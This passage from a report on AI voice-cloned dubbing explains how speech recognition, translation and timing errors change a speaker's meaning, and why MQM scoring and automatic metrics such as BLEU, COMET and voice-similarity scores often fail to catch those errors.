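The same test works for hesitation. "I think it was blue" and "It was blue" are different claims, so a dub should keep "I think" wherever accuracy matters. An "um" usually carries less meaning, and few students would miss it in a lecture. In testimony, though, it may suggest doubt. The *Code of Ethics* of TAJIT, a Texas association of court interpreters, requires members to convey all hedges, false starts and repetitions. If a minister stumbles over a question about missing money, the Spanish dub should keep the stumbling. Automatic dubbing makes such cuts tempting because hesitations take up time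 that a longer translation needs.

Court interpreting is a poor model for how a dub should handle emotion. Nevada's interpreters may convey a witness's emotion in a slightly weaker form and should not weep when the witness weeps, because weeping could look like mockery and the judge and jury can see the witness. A full dub removes the original sobs from the soundtrack, so if the new voice is toned down, viewers have only the picture to show them the speaker's emotion. The dub should therefore match that emotion more closely than an interpreter would, without exaggerating it. Ma and colleagues point out that speech software often makes up plausible emotion instead of reproducing the speaker's.

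Translators sometimes have to add information about register, the level of formality. English "you" can become the familiar *tú* or the formal *usted* in Spanish. If a politician's dub uses *tú*, voters may think the politician chose to be familiar, or even disrespectful, when the software made the choice. The specification should settle such choices before anyone generates the voice.

### Official translations as a yardstick

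Reviewers need something to compare a dub with, and an official human translation seems suitable. Kayano and Sugawara tested this assumption on statements of corporate philosophy from 33 Japanese companies. They compared each company's published English version with four others: a Google translation, a ChatGPT translation made with a minimal prompt, a ChatGPT translation made with a specification, and a Google translation that ChatGPT had revised to the same specification. Of the 20 companies that answered a question about their translation methods, 15 had used only human translators.

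Two professional reviewers marked errors, and both gave the revised Google translations the best scores. The official translations came last overall. Eighteen native English speakers, most with degrees in fields such as finance, then ranked the versions by appeal. On average, they also preferred the revised translations, and they ranked the official ones about as low as unrevised Google output.

The scoring favoured good style, since a style error counted for 1.5 points and an accuracy error for 0.7, and the 18 readers never saw the Japanese. Kayano and Sugawara did check the translations themselves and found no serious errors of meaning in any version, although ChatGPT misread at least one proper name. The study gives stronger evidence that official translations can be poor than that specifications fix them. Adding the specification to the ChatGPT prompt improved one reviewer's average error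 score from 1.04 to 0.70, but the other's barely changed, from 1.28 to 1.29.

A dub that departs from the official translation may be the better one, so a reviewer should compare both with the original speech. A good printed translation can also be wrong for a cloned voice. In its English report, the airline All Nippon Airways kept the Japanese expression *waku waku* and added a sentence explaining that it means the joy and excitement of discovery. That sentence could help a reader, but a dub that included it would make the chief executive appear to say something they never said.

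### Requirements by use

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a scheme in which reviewers mark each translation error by type and severity. It defines quality in relation to audience and purpose. The table applies that definition to cloned voices, along with the rule that anything listeners attribute to the speaker should have a basis in the original.

| Use | What the dub must preserve | What may change |
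|---|---|---|
| Drama | Characters' intentions, relationships and emotions, and the contrasts between their voices | Wording, jokes and cultural references |
| Entertainment with real people | Opinions, factual claims and whether a remark is a joke | Puns, references and filler words |
| Teaching | Claims, numbers, technical terms, the order of steps and stated uncertainty | Accent, pace, filler words and jokes |
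| News and political speech | Claims, promises, threats, insults, hedges, evasions, register and audible distress | Sentence structure and idioms, with explanations only in captions or narration |
| Medical or legal speech | All of the content, including doses, negatives, conditions and apparent mistakes, plus hesitation in testimony or a patient's account | Sentence structure, and idioms where a literal version would mislead |

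Drama allows the most rewriting because viewers know that the characters' words come from a script. Bernabo's *How, When, and Why to Use AI* (2025) describes dubbing for entertainment as localisation, which adapts cultural references as well as language. Preserving the performance matters more than preserving the wording. LSE's *How AI can make foreign language films more immersive* (2025) warns that conventional dubbing often loses emotional nuance, and argues for AI that preserves the original creative intent. A faithful film dub might replace the bicycle pun with the bee joke but keep the character's embarrassment when nobody laughs.

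Comedians and video bloggers speak as themselves, so if a dub in their cloned voice replaces one of their jokes, they appear to have told the new one. A harmless pun may be acceptable if they have agreed to that kind of change. A new joke about a politician or a religion needs their specific approval, because viewers may take it as the speaker's own opinion.

In news, keeping the original soundtrack available lets some viewers check a disputed phrase. Medical and legal dubs need a qualified person to compare the translation with the recording before anyone relies on it. If a witness makes a mistake in testimony, the dub should keep it, since the court needs to know what the witness said. If a pharmacist misstates a dose in a public English video, the right response is to correct the original and dub it again, because a translator who quietly fixes only the Spanish dub leaves English-speaking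 viewers with the wrong dose.

More than one of these standards can apply to the same recording. The pharmacist might open with a pun, explain how painkillers work and then give the daily limit. A translator could replace the pun and simplify the explanation, but the translation of "no more than fifteen milligrams a day" has to keep the number, the unit and the meaning of "no more than".

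## Errors that change what the speaker said

An automatic dub can lose a number, a unit or a qualifier such as "no more than" at any step between the original recording and the finished soundtrack. Meaning drift is any difference between what the speaker conveyed and what the dub conveys. Who can find it depends on where it starts. Someone who reads only the translated script won't notice a word mispronounced in the dub. A misheard word in the transcript will go unnoticed unless someone checks it against the original recording.

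### Where each kind of error starts

The examples in the table are invented. In them, software uses cloned voices to dub an English interview with the female chief executive of a car maker into Spanish.

| Step | Error | In the interview | In the dub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling speakers apart | Wrong speaker | A union official says, "These closures are a disgrace" | The chief executive's voice says it |
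| Recognition | Misheard word | "Fifteen plants" | *Cincuenta plantas*, "fifty plants" |
| Recognition | Invented text | Machine noise, with nobody speaking | *Gracias a todos*, "thank you, everyone" |
| Translation | Reversed negation | "We can't rule out closures" | *Podemos descartar cierres*, "we can rule out closures" |
| Translation | Wrong number | "Two billion dollars" | *Dos billones de dólares*, "two trillion dollars" |
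| Translation | Wrong name | "Our Reading plant", in the English town | *Nuestra planta de lectura*, a plant for reading |
| Translation | Misread idiom | "We tabled the closures", American English for postponing them | *Pusimos los cierres sobre la mesa*, "we put the closures up for discussion" |
| Translation | Wrong gender | "I'm an engineer" | *Soy ingeniero*, the masculine form |
| Translation | Wrong formality | "You", to a government minister | *Tú*, the familiar form |
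| Fitting the time | Omission | "No closures are planned this year" | *No hay cierres previstos*, "no closures are planned" |
| Synthesis | Mispronunciation | "She announced the closure" | *Anuncio el cierre*, "I announce the closure", instead of *anunció* |
| Synthesis | Misplaced emphasis | "We're not closing that plant", in an even tone | Heavy stress on "that", which suggests she is closing another |

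Spanish listeners would probably wonder about the plant for reading. Most of the other lines are ordinary Spanish and would give listeners no reason to doubt them.

Older recognition programs such as Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, were already known to invent text, a fault researchers call hallucination. A program that has learned to produce likely sentences can produce one even when the sound contains little evidence of what was said. Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing to Translate*, tested 22 speech translation systems and found that the problem persists. When they added the babble of other voices to clean recordings, estimated translation quality fell by at least 38%. The recognition programs in cascades often invented text in noise, and the translation programs, which had no access to the sound, repeated the inventions or made them worse.

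The main change since Whisper is that some language models now take audio directly as input. Papi and colleagues tested six of these, and all but one handled noise at least as well as the cascades. The researchers chose fairly small models, so the largest ones in use today may do better.

Some errors clearly come from the translation step. Papi and colleagues used English sentences that make a person's gender clear and checked whether the translation kept it. Cascades that translated with the model Gemma 3 scored about 26% lower for women than for men, whichever speech recognition program they used. Those that translated with another model, Tower+, scored about 4% higher for women. The chief executive's "I'm an engineer" is even harder to translate correctly because, once transcribed, it contains no clue to her gender.

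Names often go wrong too. On European Parliament speeches in English, one of the better cascades reproduced 65.1% of names and 79.2% of specialist terms exactly as they appeared in the Spanish, French or Italian reference translation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 65.8% and 81.5%. Exact matching counts harmless variants as misses, so fewer names would mislead a listener than these figures suggest.

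Shortening a translation to fit its time slot can change a claim without leaving an obvious gap. *Dub-S2ST* (2025) describes a system that adjusts its wording to the length of the slot. For a test sentence meaning "none of this happened", the system produced "nothing of that took place" when given the full time, but "nothing took place" when given 80% of it. A speaker who denied a particular accusation would seem to deny that anything had happened.

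### How a warning becomes a reassurance

Suppose a chief executive says, "We can't rule out closing fifteen plants." Many Americans barely sound the *t* in "can't", and "fifteen" and "fifty" differ mainly in their stress and final consonant. The speech recognition program transcribes the sentence as "We can rule out closing fifty plants." This is grammatical and plausible, so nothing in the transcript looks wrong.

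The translation program accurately translates the transcript as *Podemos descartar el cierre de cincuenta plantas*, and the cloned voice speaks it clearly and fluently. The correct sentence would have been *No podemos descartar el cierre de quince plantas*. Both sentences have fifteen syllables, so a timing check would find nothing unusual either.

Workers in Spain hear the chief executive rule out closures that she had warned about. Few people would take the Spanish sentence as a warning, even though ruling out fifty closures still leaves fifteen possible. If the software had misheard only the number, the dub would have exaggerated the threat, and if it had missed only the negation, the dub would have said the opposite of the original.

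Translation software can also carry over a mistake from written text. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) reports an English science question that mentioned "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets". The German translation repeated the error.

Because the English transcript is wrong, a reviewer has to listen to the original recording to find the error. The Spanish dub matches the faulty transcript, and so will a translation of the dub back into English. If a direct system with no transcript had made the same dub, the reviewer could still hear that it was wrong, but might never learn whether the model had failed at recognizing the words or at translating them.

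### Scoring errors with MQM

In 2014, an EU-funded project introduced Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for marking translation errors by type and severity. The MQM Community Group of the web standards body W3C listed more than 100 types of error in a 2018 draft.

The current version has seven broad categories: accuracy, terminology, linguistic conventions, style, locale conventions, audience appropriateness, and design and markup. Each project uses only the error types it needs. Most changes in meaning fall under accuracy, which includes mistranslation, omission and addition. It also includes overtranslation, where the translation is more specific than the original, and undertranslation, where it is less specific.

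These categories describe how an error appears in the translation, not what caused it, so "fifty" for "fifteen" is a mistranslation whichever program made the mistake. Because the scheme comes from written translation, a dubbing reviewer needs to add categories for mispronunciation, misplaced emphasis and lines in the wrong person's voice.

Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, set out four levels of severity and their default weights.

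| Severity | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or an error that isn't the translator's fault | 0 |
| Minor | Limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the content is | 1 |
| Major | Serious effect on any of these, for example through a significant change of meaning | 5 |
| Critical | Makes the whole content unfit for its purpose, or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm | 25 |

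TRG's *Preliminary Stage*, part of an MQM tutorial, has the same default weights, but organisations can set their own. The European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, in its *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024), uses 50 for a minor error, 150 for a major one and 1,500 for a critical one. A critical error therefore counts as much as 30 minor ones, compared with 25 under the default weights.

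The basic formula has three steps:

Penalty points = the sum, over all types and severities, of number of errors × severity weight × type weight

Points per 100 words = penalty points ÷ number of words × 100

Score = 100 − points per 100 words

The type weight is normally 1, but a client can raise it for the error types that matter most, such as accuracy in a legal text. The word count is usually that of the source text.

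Suppose the interview has 1,500 words and the dub contains three minor errors as well as the sentence about the plants. A false statement about closures could cause serious financial and reputational harm, so the reviewer marks it critical. The total is 3 × 1 + 1 × 25 = 28 points. That is about 1.9 points per 100 words (28 ÷ 1,500 × 100), which gives a score of 98.1.

Whether 98.1 is good enough depends on the pass mark. Lommel and colleagues give the examples of a legal translation client, who might require 99.5, and a client for technical help that users write for one another, who might accept 97.2. The table applies both pass marks to the interview and three variations.

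| Dub | Points per 100 words | Score | Pass mark 99.5 | Pass mark 97.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 words, three minor errors and one critical | 1.87 | 98.13 | Fail | Pass |
| 1,500 words, 28 minor errors | 1.87 | 98.13 | Fail | Pass |
| 1,500 words, three minor errors, with the reversal marked major | 0.53 | 99.47 | Fail | Pass |
| 15,000 words, three minor errors and one critical | 0.19 | 99.81 | Pass | Pass |

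At the lower pass mark, the dub that reverses the chief executive's meaning passes with the same score as one that has 28 minor errors. In a recording ten times as long, the same reversal passes even the legal standard. Lommel and colleagues note that many quality systems avoid this by failing any translation with a single critical error. A dub in a cloned voice needs that rule because listeners will quote the reversed sentence, and the other 1,490 or so words don't correct it.

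The rule works only if reviewers recognise the error as critical, and definitions of a critical error differ. *TQLite* (2026) uses a language model to mark errors. Its instructions define a critical error as one that inhibits comprehension of the text, and a minor error as one that neither disrupts the flow nor hinders comprehension. The false sentence about fifty plants is easy to understand, so it would be minor if a reviewer took those instructions literally.

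Trained reviewers also disagree. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators mark errors in Chinese-English and English-German news translations. Agreement between reviewers' scores on which of two translations was better was 0.22 for Chinese-English and 0.23 for English-German, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When two translations contained the same error, the same reviewer marked it consistently in both only 27% of the time in Chinese-English and 45% in English-German. Showing reviewers the translations side by side raised this to 68% and 79%.

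A difference of a few tenths of a point between two dubs may therefore depend on who reviewed them. Reviewers would probably agree more readily on whether the chief executive had ruled out closures, though Song and colleagues did not test reversals of meaning separately.

### How often each type occurs

Papi and colleagues asked five native speakers to mark errors in the output of three systems: a cascade, a language model that takes audio as input, and a direct speech-to-text translation model. The reviewers covered 60 items in each of eight language pairs, which combined English with German, Spanish, Italian, Chinese or Dutch. The table lists the seven most common error types and each type's share of a system's total errors.

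| Error type | Cascade | Language model with audio input | Direct translation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 71 (45.2%) | 64 (41.3%) | 77 (46.1%) |
| Wrong term | 18 (11.5%) | 21 (13.5%) | 21 (12.6%) |
| Overtranslation | 14 (8.9%) | 12 (7.7%) | 7 (4.2%) |
| Unidiomatic style | 9 (5.7%) | 8 (5.2%) | 8 (4.8%) |
| Grammar | 7 (4.5%) | 5 (3.2%) | 12 (7.2%) |
| Omission | 6 (3.8%) | 10 (6.5%) | 5 (3.0%) |
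| Undertranslation | 4 (2.5%) | 9 (5.8%) | 7 (4.2%) |

The three designs made similar numbers of errors and mostly the same kinds. The language model left things out more often, but by only four or five omissions. Additions were not among the top seven error types. The recordings were mostly clean, single sentences, and recognition software is less likely to invent text from these than from a noisy video. The systems also had no time slots to fill, so these figures are weak evidence about omissions in dubbing.

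Almost half of the errors fall under "mistranslation", which could mean a slightly wrong verb or a reversed promise. *LQM* (2026) describes the same difficulty in written translation between English and seven Arabic dialects. Six annotators checked the output of six language models and marked 3,673 mistranslations (60% of all errors) and 453 additions (7%). They found that "mistranslation" had become a catch-all that included problems with honorifics and forms of address, as well as sentences that no longer did what the speaker intended, such as a request that comes across as an order.

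Neither study separates reversed negations or wrong numbers from other errors. Other research may soon give even less detail about error types. WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, has replaced MQM with Error Span Annotation in its general task, according to *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026). Reviewers using that method mark an error's location and severity, but not its type.

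Thellmann and colleagues tested whether translation errors matter, using exam-style questions that the translation service DeepL had translated from English into other European languages. Professional translators marked errors in 225 items across nine of the languages. In Slovenian, "feet" had become metres, which spoiled a calculation. In Danish, a question about a shorter stopping distance had become one about a shorter stopping time. After the researchers adjusted for the models' performance on the English originals and for faults in the English, language models scored about six to eight percentage points lower on questions with translation errors. Many of the errors must therefore have affected the substance of the questions. The questions were written text, so the result does not include any losses from speech recognition.

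### Catchphrases in film subtitles

A translation can get every word right and still lose what the speaker meant. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) examines 71 lines from five Soviet comedies that Russian speakers still quote as memes. The lines were the most popular answers when an independent blogger asked readers for their favourite quotations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 translated the complete subtitles into English. Zamaraeva, a native Russian speaker who has worked as a translator, scored their versions of the 71 lines without knowing which model or instructions had produced each one.

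The scores below are major errors per line, with five minor errors counting as one major error. "Explained" means the model also received a list of the lines and a short, human-approved explanation of why each was difficult.

| Film | Lines | GPT-6 Sol alone | GPT-6 Sol, explained | Opus 5.5 alone | Opus 5.5, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ivan Vasilievich* | 11 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
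| *The Diamond Arm* | 23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| *Gentlemen of Fortune* | 18 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| *Carnival Night* | 8 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| *The Pokrov Gates* | 11 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Across all 71 lines, the explanations reduced the average from 0.26 to 0.07 for GPT-6 Sol and from 0.30 to 0.08 for Opus 5.5. The models could usually write a good line when given an explanation of what it had to do.

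Some of the errors changed facts as well as jokes. A character in *Ivan Vasilievich* lists a tape recorder from a man called Shpak and a medallion from an ambassador. Someone has stolen both, but without an explanation the models wrote that Shpak and the ambassador have them. In another scene, a tsar's banquet offers heaps of real caviar, while the rare foreign delicacy is a cheap canned spread that Russians call "eggplant caviar". Without a warning, both models called the spread caviar in every translation, which suggests to English speakers that it is real caviar. With the warning, they avoided the mistake every time, but GPT-5.2, an older model, still made it in 11 of 14 attempts.

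GPT-5.2 turned a sarcastic "Some cook you are!" into "You helpless oaf!" in some versions. In a cloned voice, a real person would seem to have said the insult.

Models are less reliable at finding such lines on their own. When they searched the web for each film's famous quotations, Opus 5.5 found 58 of 71 and explained 47 correctly, while GPT-6 Sol found 53 and explained 40 correctly, as judged by another AI model. A podcast's running joke would probably be harder to find, because fewer web pages would explain it.

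Zamaraeva scored only one translation for each combination of film, model and instructions, and nobody else checked her scores. The lines were also far harder than average, so the results can't show how often the models would mistranslate ordinary dialogue. The models also didn't have to fit the words to an actor's timing.

### Differences between languages

Developers call a language high-resource if there is plenty of recorded speech and translated text to train software on, and low-resource if there is little. YouTube tells creators that dubbing quality may not be the same in every language and marks some languages as experimental, but its help page gives no error rates. YouTube dubs Swahili, Urdu and Vietnamese only into English, and some speakers of those languages won't know enough English to check whether the dub changed their words.

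Human scores are unreliable for comparing languages because each language usually has its own reviewers. In the evaluation by Papi and colleagues, the cascade averaged 94.8 out of 100 from Spanish to English but 63.5 from English to Dutch. Dutch doesn't lack training material, so a stricter reviewer may explain much of the gap.

Comparing systems within one language avoids that problem. The cascade scored 76.0 from English to Chinese, against 54.9 for the direct model, but the direct model was ahead from English to Spanish, with 89.6 against 80.3. A studio that tests a tool in Spanish therefore can't assume it will do equally well in Chinese.

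The clearest evidence comes from Papi and colleagues, who used recordings of people reading the same passages in Standard Mandarin and in their own regional dialect. For cascades that used Whisper, estimated translation quality was about 39% to 43% lower for the dialects. Accents also caused trouble in better-resourced languages, with South Asian English, Austrian German and the Spanish of the Río de la Plata region around Buenos Aires among the hardest. A dub is therefore more likely to change what a farmer with a strong regional accent said than what a newsreader said, even if both speak the same language.

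AI can sometimes translate well into languages with less training material. Zamaraeva and colleagues also had GPT-6 Sol translate *Ivan Vasilievich* into Galician, a regional language of north-western Spain. An AI judge rated the lines translated with the explanations close in quality to the approved translations. The test covered only 11 lines from one film, and Galician is closely related to Portuguese and Spanish, so the result is weak evidence for Swahili or Urdu. The test also used a clean script, whereas dubbing starts with speech recognition.

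### Missing figures for finished dubs

None of these studies counted errors by type in a finished dub. Papi and colleagues examined only translated text, and the film study used no speech. Their figures therefore leave out errors made when software shortens a line, pronounces it or assigns it to a speaker.

Studies of dubbing itself usually collect ratings. Choi and colleagues asked listeners about the timing and naturalness of the X-Dubbing system. Koudounas and colleagues asked viewers of dubbed clips whether the meaning was "accurately and completely conveyed", but they collected scores, not counts of errors. In *Can Hierarchical Cross-Modal Fusion Predict Human Perception of AI Dubbed Content?*, Dasare, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained software on 12,000 clips dubbed between Hindi and English to predict people's ratings. The same score of four out of five could mean that the wording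 is slightly loose throughout or that one sentence says the opposite of the original.

The most useful missing figure is the rate of reversed negations and wrong numbers per 1,000 sentences of dubbed speech in each language. Even one reversed negation per 1,000 sentences would affect about one in ten 100-sentence videos, and a listening test with a dozen short clips would probably miss it.

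## How well tests detect lost meaning, voice and emotion

Few companies could pay bilingual reviewers to compare every sentence of every dub with the original, so developers use software that scores each dub. The scores differ in what they compare. The errors in this table come from the invented interview with the car maker's chief executive.

| Test | What it compares | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
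| ASR-BLEU | The words in a transcript of the dub and in a human reference translation | The *no* missing from *No podemos descartar*, "we can't rule out" |
| COMET | The meaning of that transcript, the reference and the original text, as a trained model estimates it | The union official's line in the chief executive's voice |
| BLASER | Numerical summaries of the original and dubbed speech | Heavy stress on "that" in "We're not closing that plant" |
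| Back-translation | The original text and a translation of the dub back into English | *Dos billones*, "two trillion", for "two billion" |
| Quality estimation | The original text and the translation, with no reference | "Fifteen" transcribed as "fifty" before translation |

### Counting shared words

ASR-BLEU begins with automatic speech recognition (ASR), which transcribes the dub. BLEU, a word-overlap score from 2002, then compares the transcript with a human translation:

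BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of the dub's words that also appear in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for sequences of two, three and four words. BP is a penalty for short translations. It is e^(1 − r/c) if the dub has *c* words and the reference has a larger number, *r*, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the reference is *No podemos descartar el cierre de quince plantas*, which has eight words. If the dub leaves out *no*, every remaining sequence matches, so all four shares are 1. The penalty is e^(1 − 8/7), or about 0.87, so a sentence that means the opposite of the original scores 87 out of 100. *No descartamos cerrar quince fábricas*, "we aren't ruling out closing fifteen factories", is an acceptable translation, but it scores zero because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference.

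Speech recognition adds its own errors. *A Textless Metric for Speech-to-Speech Comparison* (2022) found that ASR-BLEU for single sentences was a poor guide to the BLEU score of the underlying text, even with a version of Whisper that got only about 10% of words wrong on a public test set. Recognition can also hide a mistake. If the cloned voice says *anuncio* ("I announce") where it should say *anunció* ("she announced"), a recogniser that favours likely sentences may write the correct word.

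### Scores that estimate meaning

COMET is a model trained on people's ratings of translations. It converts the original text, the translation and a reference translation into lists of numbers, then predicts the rating a person would give, so a good paraphrase can score well. Shayegh and colleagues found that popular translation scores generally track accuracy of meaning more closely than fluency, which is the right priority for most dubs.

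The same COMET score can reflect different translation quality in different languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested this by adding serious errors to good translations of 102 English sentences into nine languages. Native speakers checked the errors, so translations with the same number of errors should have scored about the same in every language. COMET's average scores varied between languages by 2.5% with one error per sentence and by 7.6% with five, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. For xCOMET, a version designed to point out errors, the variation rose from 10% to 29%. A pass mark that works for Spanish could therefore be too lenient for Japanese. On individual translations, COMET's agreement with the true order of quality was 0.42 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect. A language model wrote the errors, and errors made by real translation systems may affect the scores differently.

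BLEU and COMET need a human translation for comparison, which a newly uploaded video rarely has. Quality estimation tools such as COMETKiwi don't need one, because they predict a rating from the original text and the translation alone. BLASER needs no text at all. It turns speech into lists of numbers and compares them, since sentences with the same meaning get similar lists in any language. *BLASER* (2022) reports that, in tests on seven language directions, the metric agreed with human ratings at least about as well as strong text-based scores did.

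Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, compared COMETKiwi and BLASER scores with human ratings of translated conference talks. With human transcripts, COMETKiwi's agreement with the human rankings was 0.33 for German and 0.36 for Chinese. With automatic transcripts, in which 24% of the words were wrong, it fell to 0.28 and 0.29. BLASER's agreement was 0.22 and 0.27. All of these figures are too low to trust either metric's score for a single sentence.

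The researchers also tested whether the scores reflected how a sentence was spoken. One test paired a translation that matched the speaker's gender with one that did not, such as *ingeniera* and *ingeniero* for a female engineer. BLASER scored the correct version higher about 52% of the time and COMETKiwi 55% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The other test used English sentences whose correct translation depended on stress, pauses, intonation, emotion or politeness. COMETKiwi was right exactly 50% of the time, as expected because it processes only text, but BLASER reached at most 51.5% even though it received the audio.

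A language model trained on human ratings and given both the audio and the transcript agreed better with the overall rankings, scoring 0.50 on average. It still failed both special tests. Züfle and colleagues think one reason is that the training ratings include too few sentences where the manner of speaking matters. The study shows that these scores do not capture cues in the original speech. Because all the translations were written, it did not test whether the scores can detect a wrong tone in a dub.

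### Translating the dub back

Back-translation appeals to producers who don't speak the language of the dub. Another translator or program translates a Spanish dub, for example, back into English, and the producer compares the result with what the speaker said. If the speaker said that closures couldn't be ruled out but the dub says *Podemos descartar cierres*, the back-translation is "We can rule out closures", and the producer sees the reversal at once.

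The producer is now looking at the work of two translators, and the second can cancel out the first one's mistake or make a new one, as in these invented cases.

| Original | Dub | Back-translation | What the producer concludes | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two billion dollars" | *Dos billones de dólares* | "Two billion dollars" | The dub is right | The dub says two trillion |
| "We tabled the closures", meaning postponed them | *Pusimos los cierres sobre la mesa* | "We tabled the closures" | The dub is right | The dub says they put the closures up for discussion |
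| "You", to a minister | *Tú* | "You" | The dub is right | The dub is too familiar |
| "She announced the closure" | *Anunció el cierre* | "He announced the closure" | The dub has the wrong person | The dub is right, and the second translator guessed the gender |
| "Two billion dollars" | *Dos mil millones de dólares* | "Two million dollars" | The dub has the wrong number | The dub is right |

In the first case, both translators take *billones* to mean "billions" because the words look alike. In the second, the back-translator uses "tabled" in its British sense, which is the opposite of the American one. A program that confuses two words in one direction may well confuse them in the other, so using the same program for both steps makes a hidden error more likely. A better translator wouldn't solve the problem with *tú*, because English has only one word for "you".

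*How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) used back-translation for another purpose, to replace a missing transcript of the original when calculating scores like COMET. These scores matched human ratings collected by Papi and colleagues clearly better than quality estimation did. But they also used a human reference translation, so the result isn't evidence that a producer can rely on back-translation alone.

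### What a voice similarity score measures

To measure speaker similarity, a program turns each recording into a list of numbers that summarises the voice, then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in lists *a* and *b* and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real lists usually have hundreds of numbers. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, but the score is not the probability that the voices belong to the same person.

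A moderately high score for voice similarity can mean very little. Futami and colleagues, who built the translation system Kraken, also tested Meta's SeamlessM4T with its default voice, which does not copy the speaker's. SeamlessM4T still scored 0.66 for similarity to the original speakers, against 0.75 for Kraken, which does copy the voice. When the researchers asked people to rate how well SeamlessM4T's voice matched the speaker in a different set of clips, the average was 1.08 on a scale from 1 to 5.

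*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners about whether two recordings came from the same person. The voices belonged to 100 public figures, and a commercial program made the clones. Listeners judged a clone and its real speaker to be different people in 41% of responses. They also judged two real recordings of one person to be different people in 31% of responses, so the clones account for only part of the confusion. When the recordings came from two different people of the same gender and a similar age and accent, listeners judged them to be the same person in 26% of responses.

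The best of the 11 programs in the study explained only 61% of the explainable variation in listeners' answers. At the same high similarity score, listeners were less likely to accept a clone than a real recording. All the speech was in American English, and in 78% of trials the listener did not correctly name the speaker. A podcast's regular audience knows the host's voice, and a dub also changes the language, so the percentages could be quite different for a dubbed podcast.

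Developers usually choose these programs for their accuracy at verifying speakers, which is a different task. One program in Tang and Groh's study had a 12% error rate at verification but predicted listeners' judgments as well as programs with error rates below 2%. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026) also concluded that verification accuracy is an unreliable guide to how similar voices sound to people. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used programs mainly capture a voice's tone colour and pitch range and neglect its rhythm. An evenly paced clone of a podcaster known for long pauses and sudden bursts of speech could therefore score well but still sound wrong to fans.

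### Measuring emotion

Emotion scores often use the same cosine formula to compare lists of numbers from a program trained to recognise emotions. *The False Resonance* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that emotion2vec, the most widely used of these programs, scored random pairs of recordings between 0.92 and 0.98. A dub with an emotion similarity of 0.95 may therefore match the original's emotion no better than a random recording would.

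They then gave the programs a reference recording and two others, only one of which had the same emotion, so random guessing would be right half the time. When the recording with the wrong emotion was in the reference speaker's voice and the right one was in someone else's, emotion2vec chose correctly only 38% of the time on one English collection and 44% on another. When the wrong recording instead shared the reference's words, emotion2vec was right 20% and 3% of the time. A newer version, emotion2vec+ base, was right 52% and 53% of the time in the two tests on the first collection.

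Cosine scores meant to compare the emotion in two recordings can also rise when the voices match, which is a problem for dubs in a cloned voice. If a chief executive sounds angry in English, a calm Spanish dub in her own voice could score higher than an angry one in a stock voice. Training on human judgments seems to help. In *Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity* (2026), Tsai, Lin and colleagues trained a program on people's judgments of which of two recordings was closer in emotion to a third. The program predicted such judgments significantly better than cosine scores did.

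### COMPASS: 46 measures side by side

In June 2026, Koudounas and colleagues combined 46 measures in a toolkit called COMPASS. The measures cover the written translation, the spoken translation, naturalness, the speaker's voice, emotion and intonation, timing, text length and lip movements. They tested 1,248 combinations of system and language. In these tests, 46 systems translated ten languages into English, 42 systems translated English into those ten, and the same 46 systems also translated eight languages from a second collection, CVSS.

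The table shows four representative systems translating into English. The first three columns of scores come from FLEURS, a collection of recordings of people reading sentences aloud.

| System | Translation (COMET) | Speaker similarity | Naturalness (1–5) | Translation on CVSS (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step cascade | 0.861 | 0.915 | 3.07 | 0.809 |
| Three-step cascade | 0.852 | 0.805 | 3.33 | 0.646 |
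| SeamlessM4T | 0.833 | 0.663 | 3.06 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.880 | 0.606 | 3.59 | 0.838 |

The two-step cascade translates speech straight into text in the target language, then converts that text to speech. The three-step cascade transcribes the original speech before translating it. The other two are direct systems.

Koudounas and colleagues report gaps of more than 30% between the best and worst systems in naturalness and speaker preservation, but of only a few points in translation quality. For speaker similarity, the lowest score is 34% below the highest. The naturalness gap is only 15% for translation into English but 44% for translation from English. A different program scored naturalness for translation from English, giving the two-step cascade 2.41 and Qwen3-Omni 4.32.

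Translation quality differed by less than five points on FLEURS but by 19 on CVSS. The three-step cascade got stuck repeating the same phrases on Spanish, French and Italian, where its COMET score fell to about 0.39. Its naturalness score on CVSS was still 2.89, almost the same as the other cascade's 2.88, so anyone checking only naturalness would have missed the repetition.

### What people preferred

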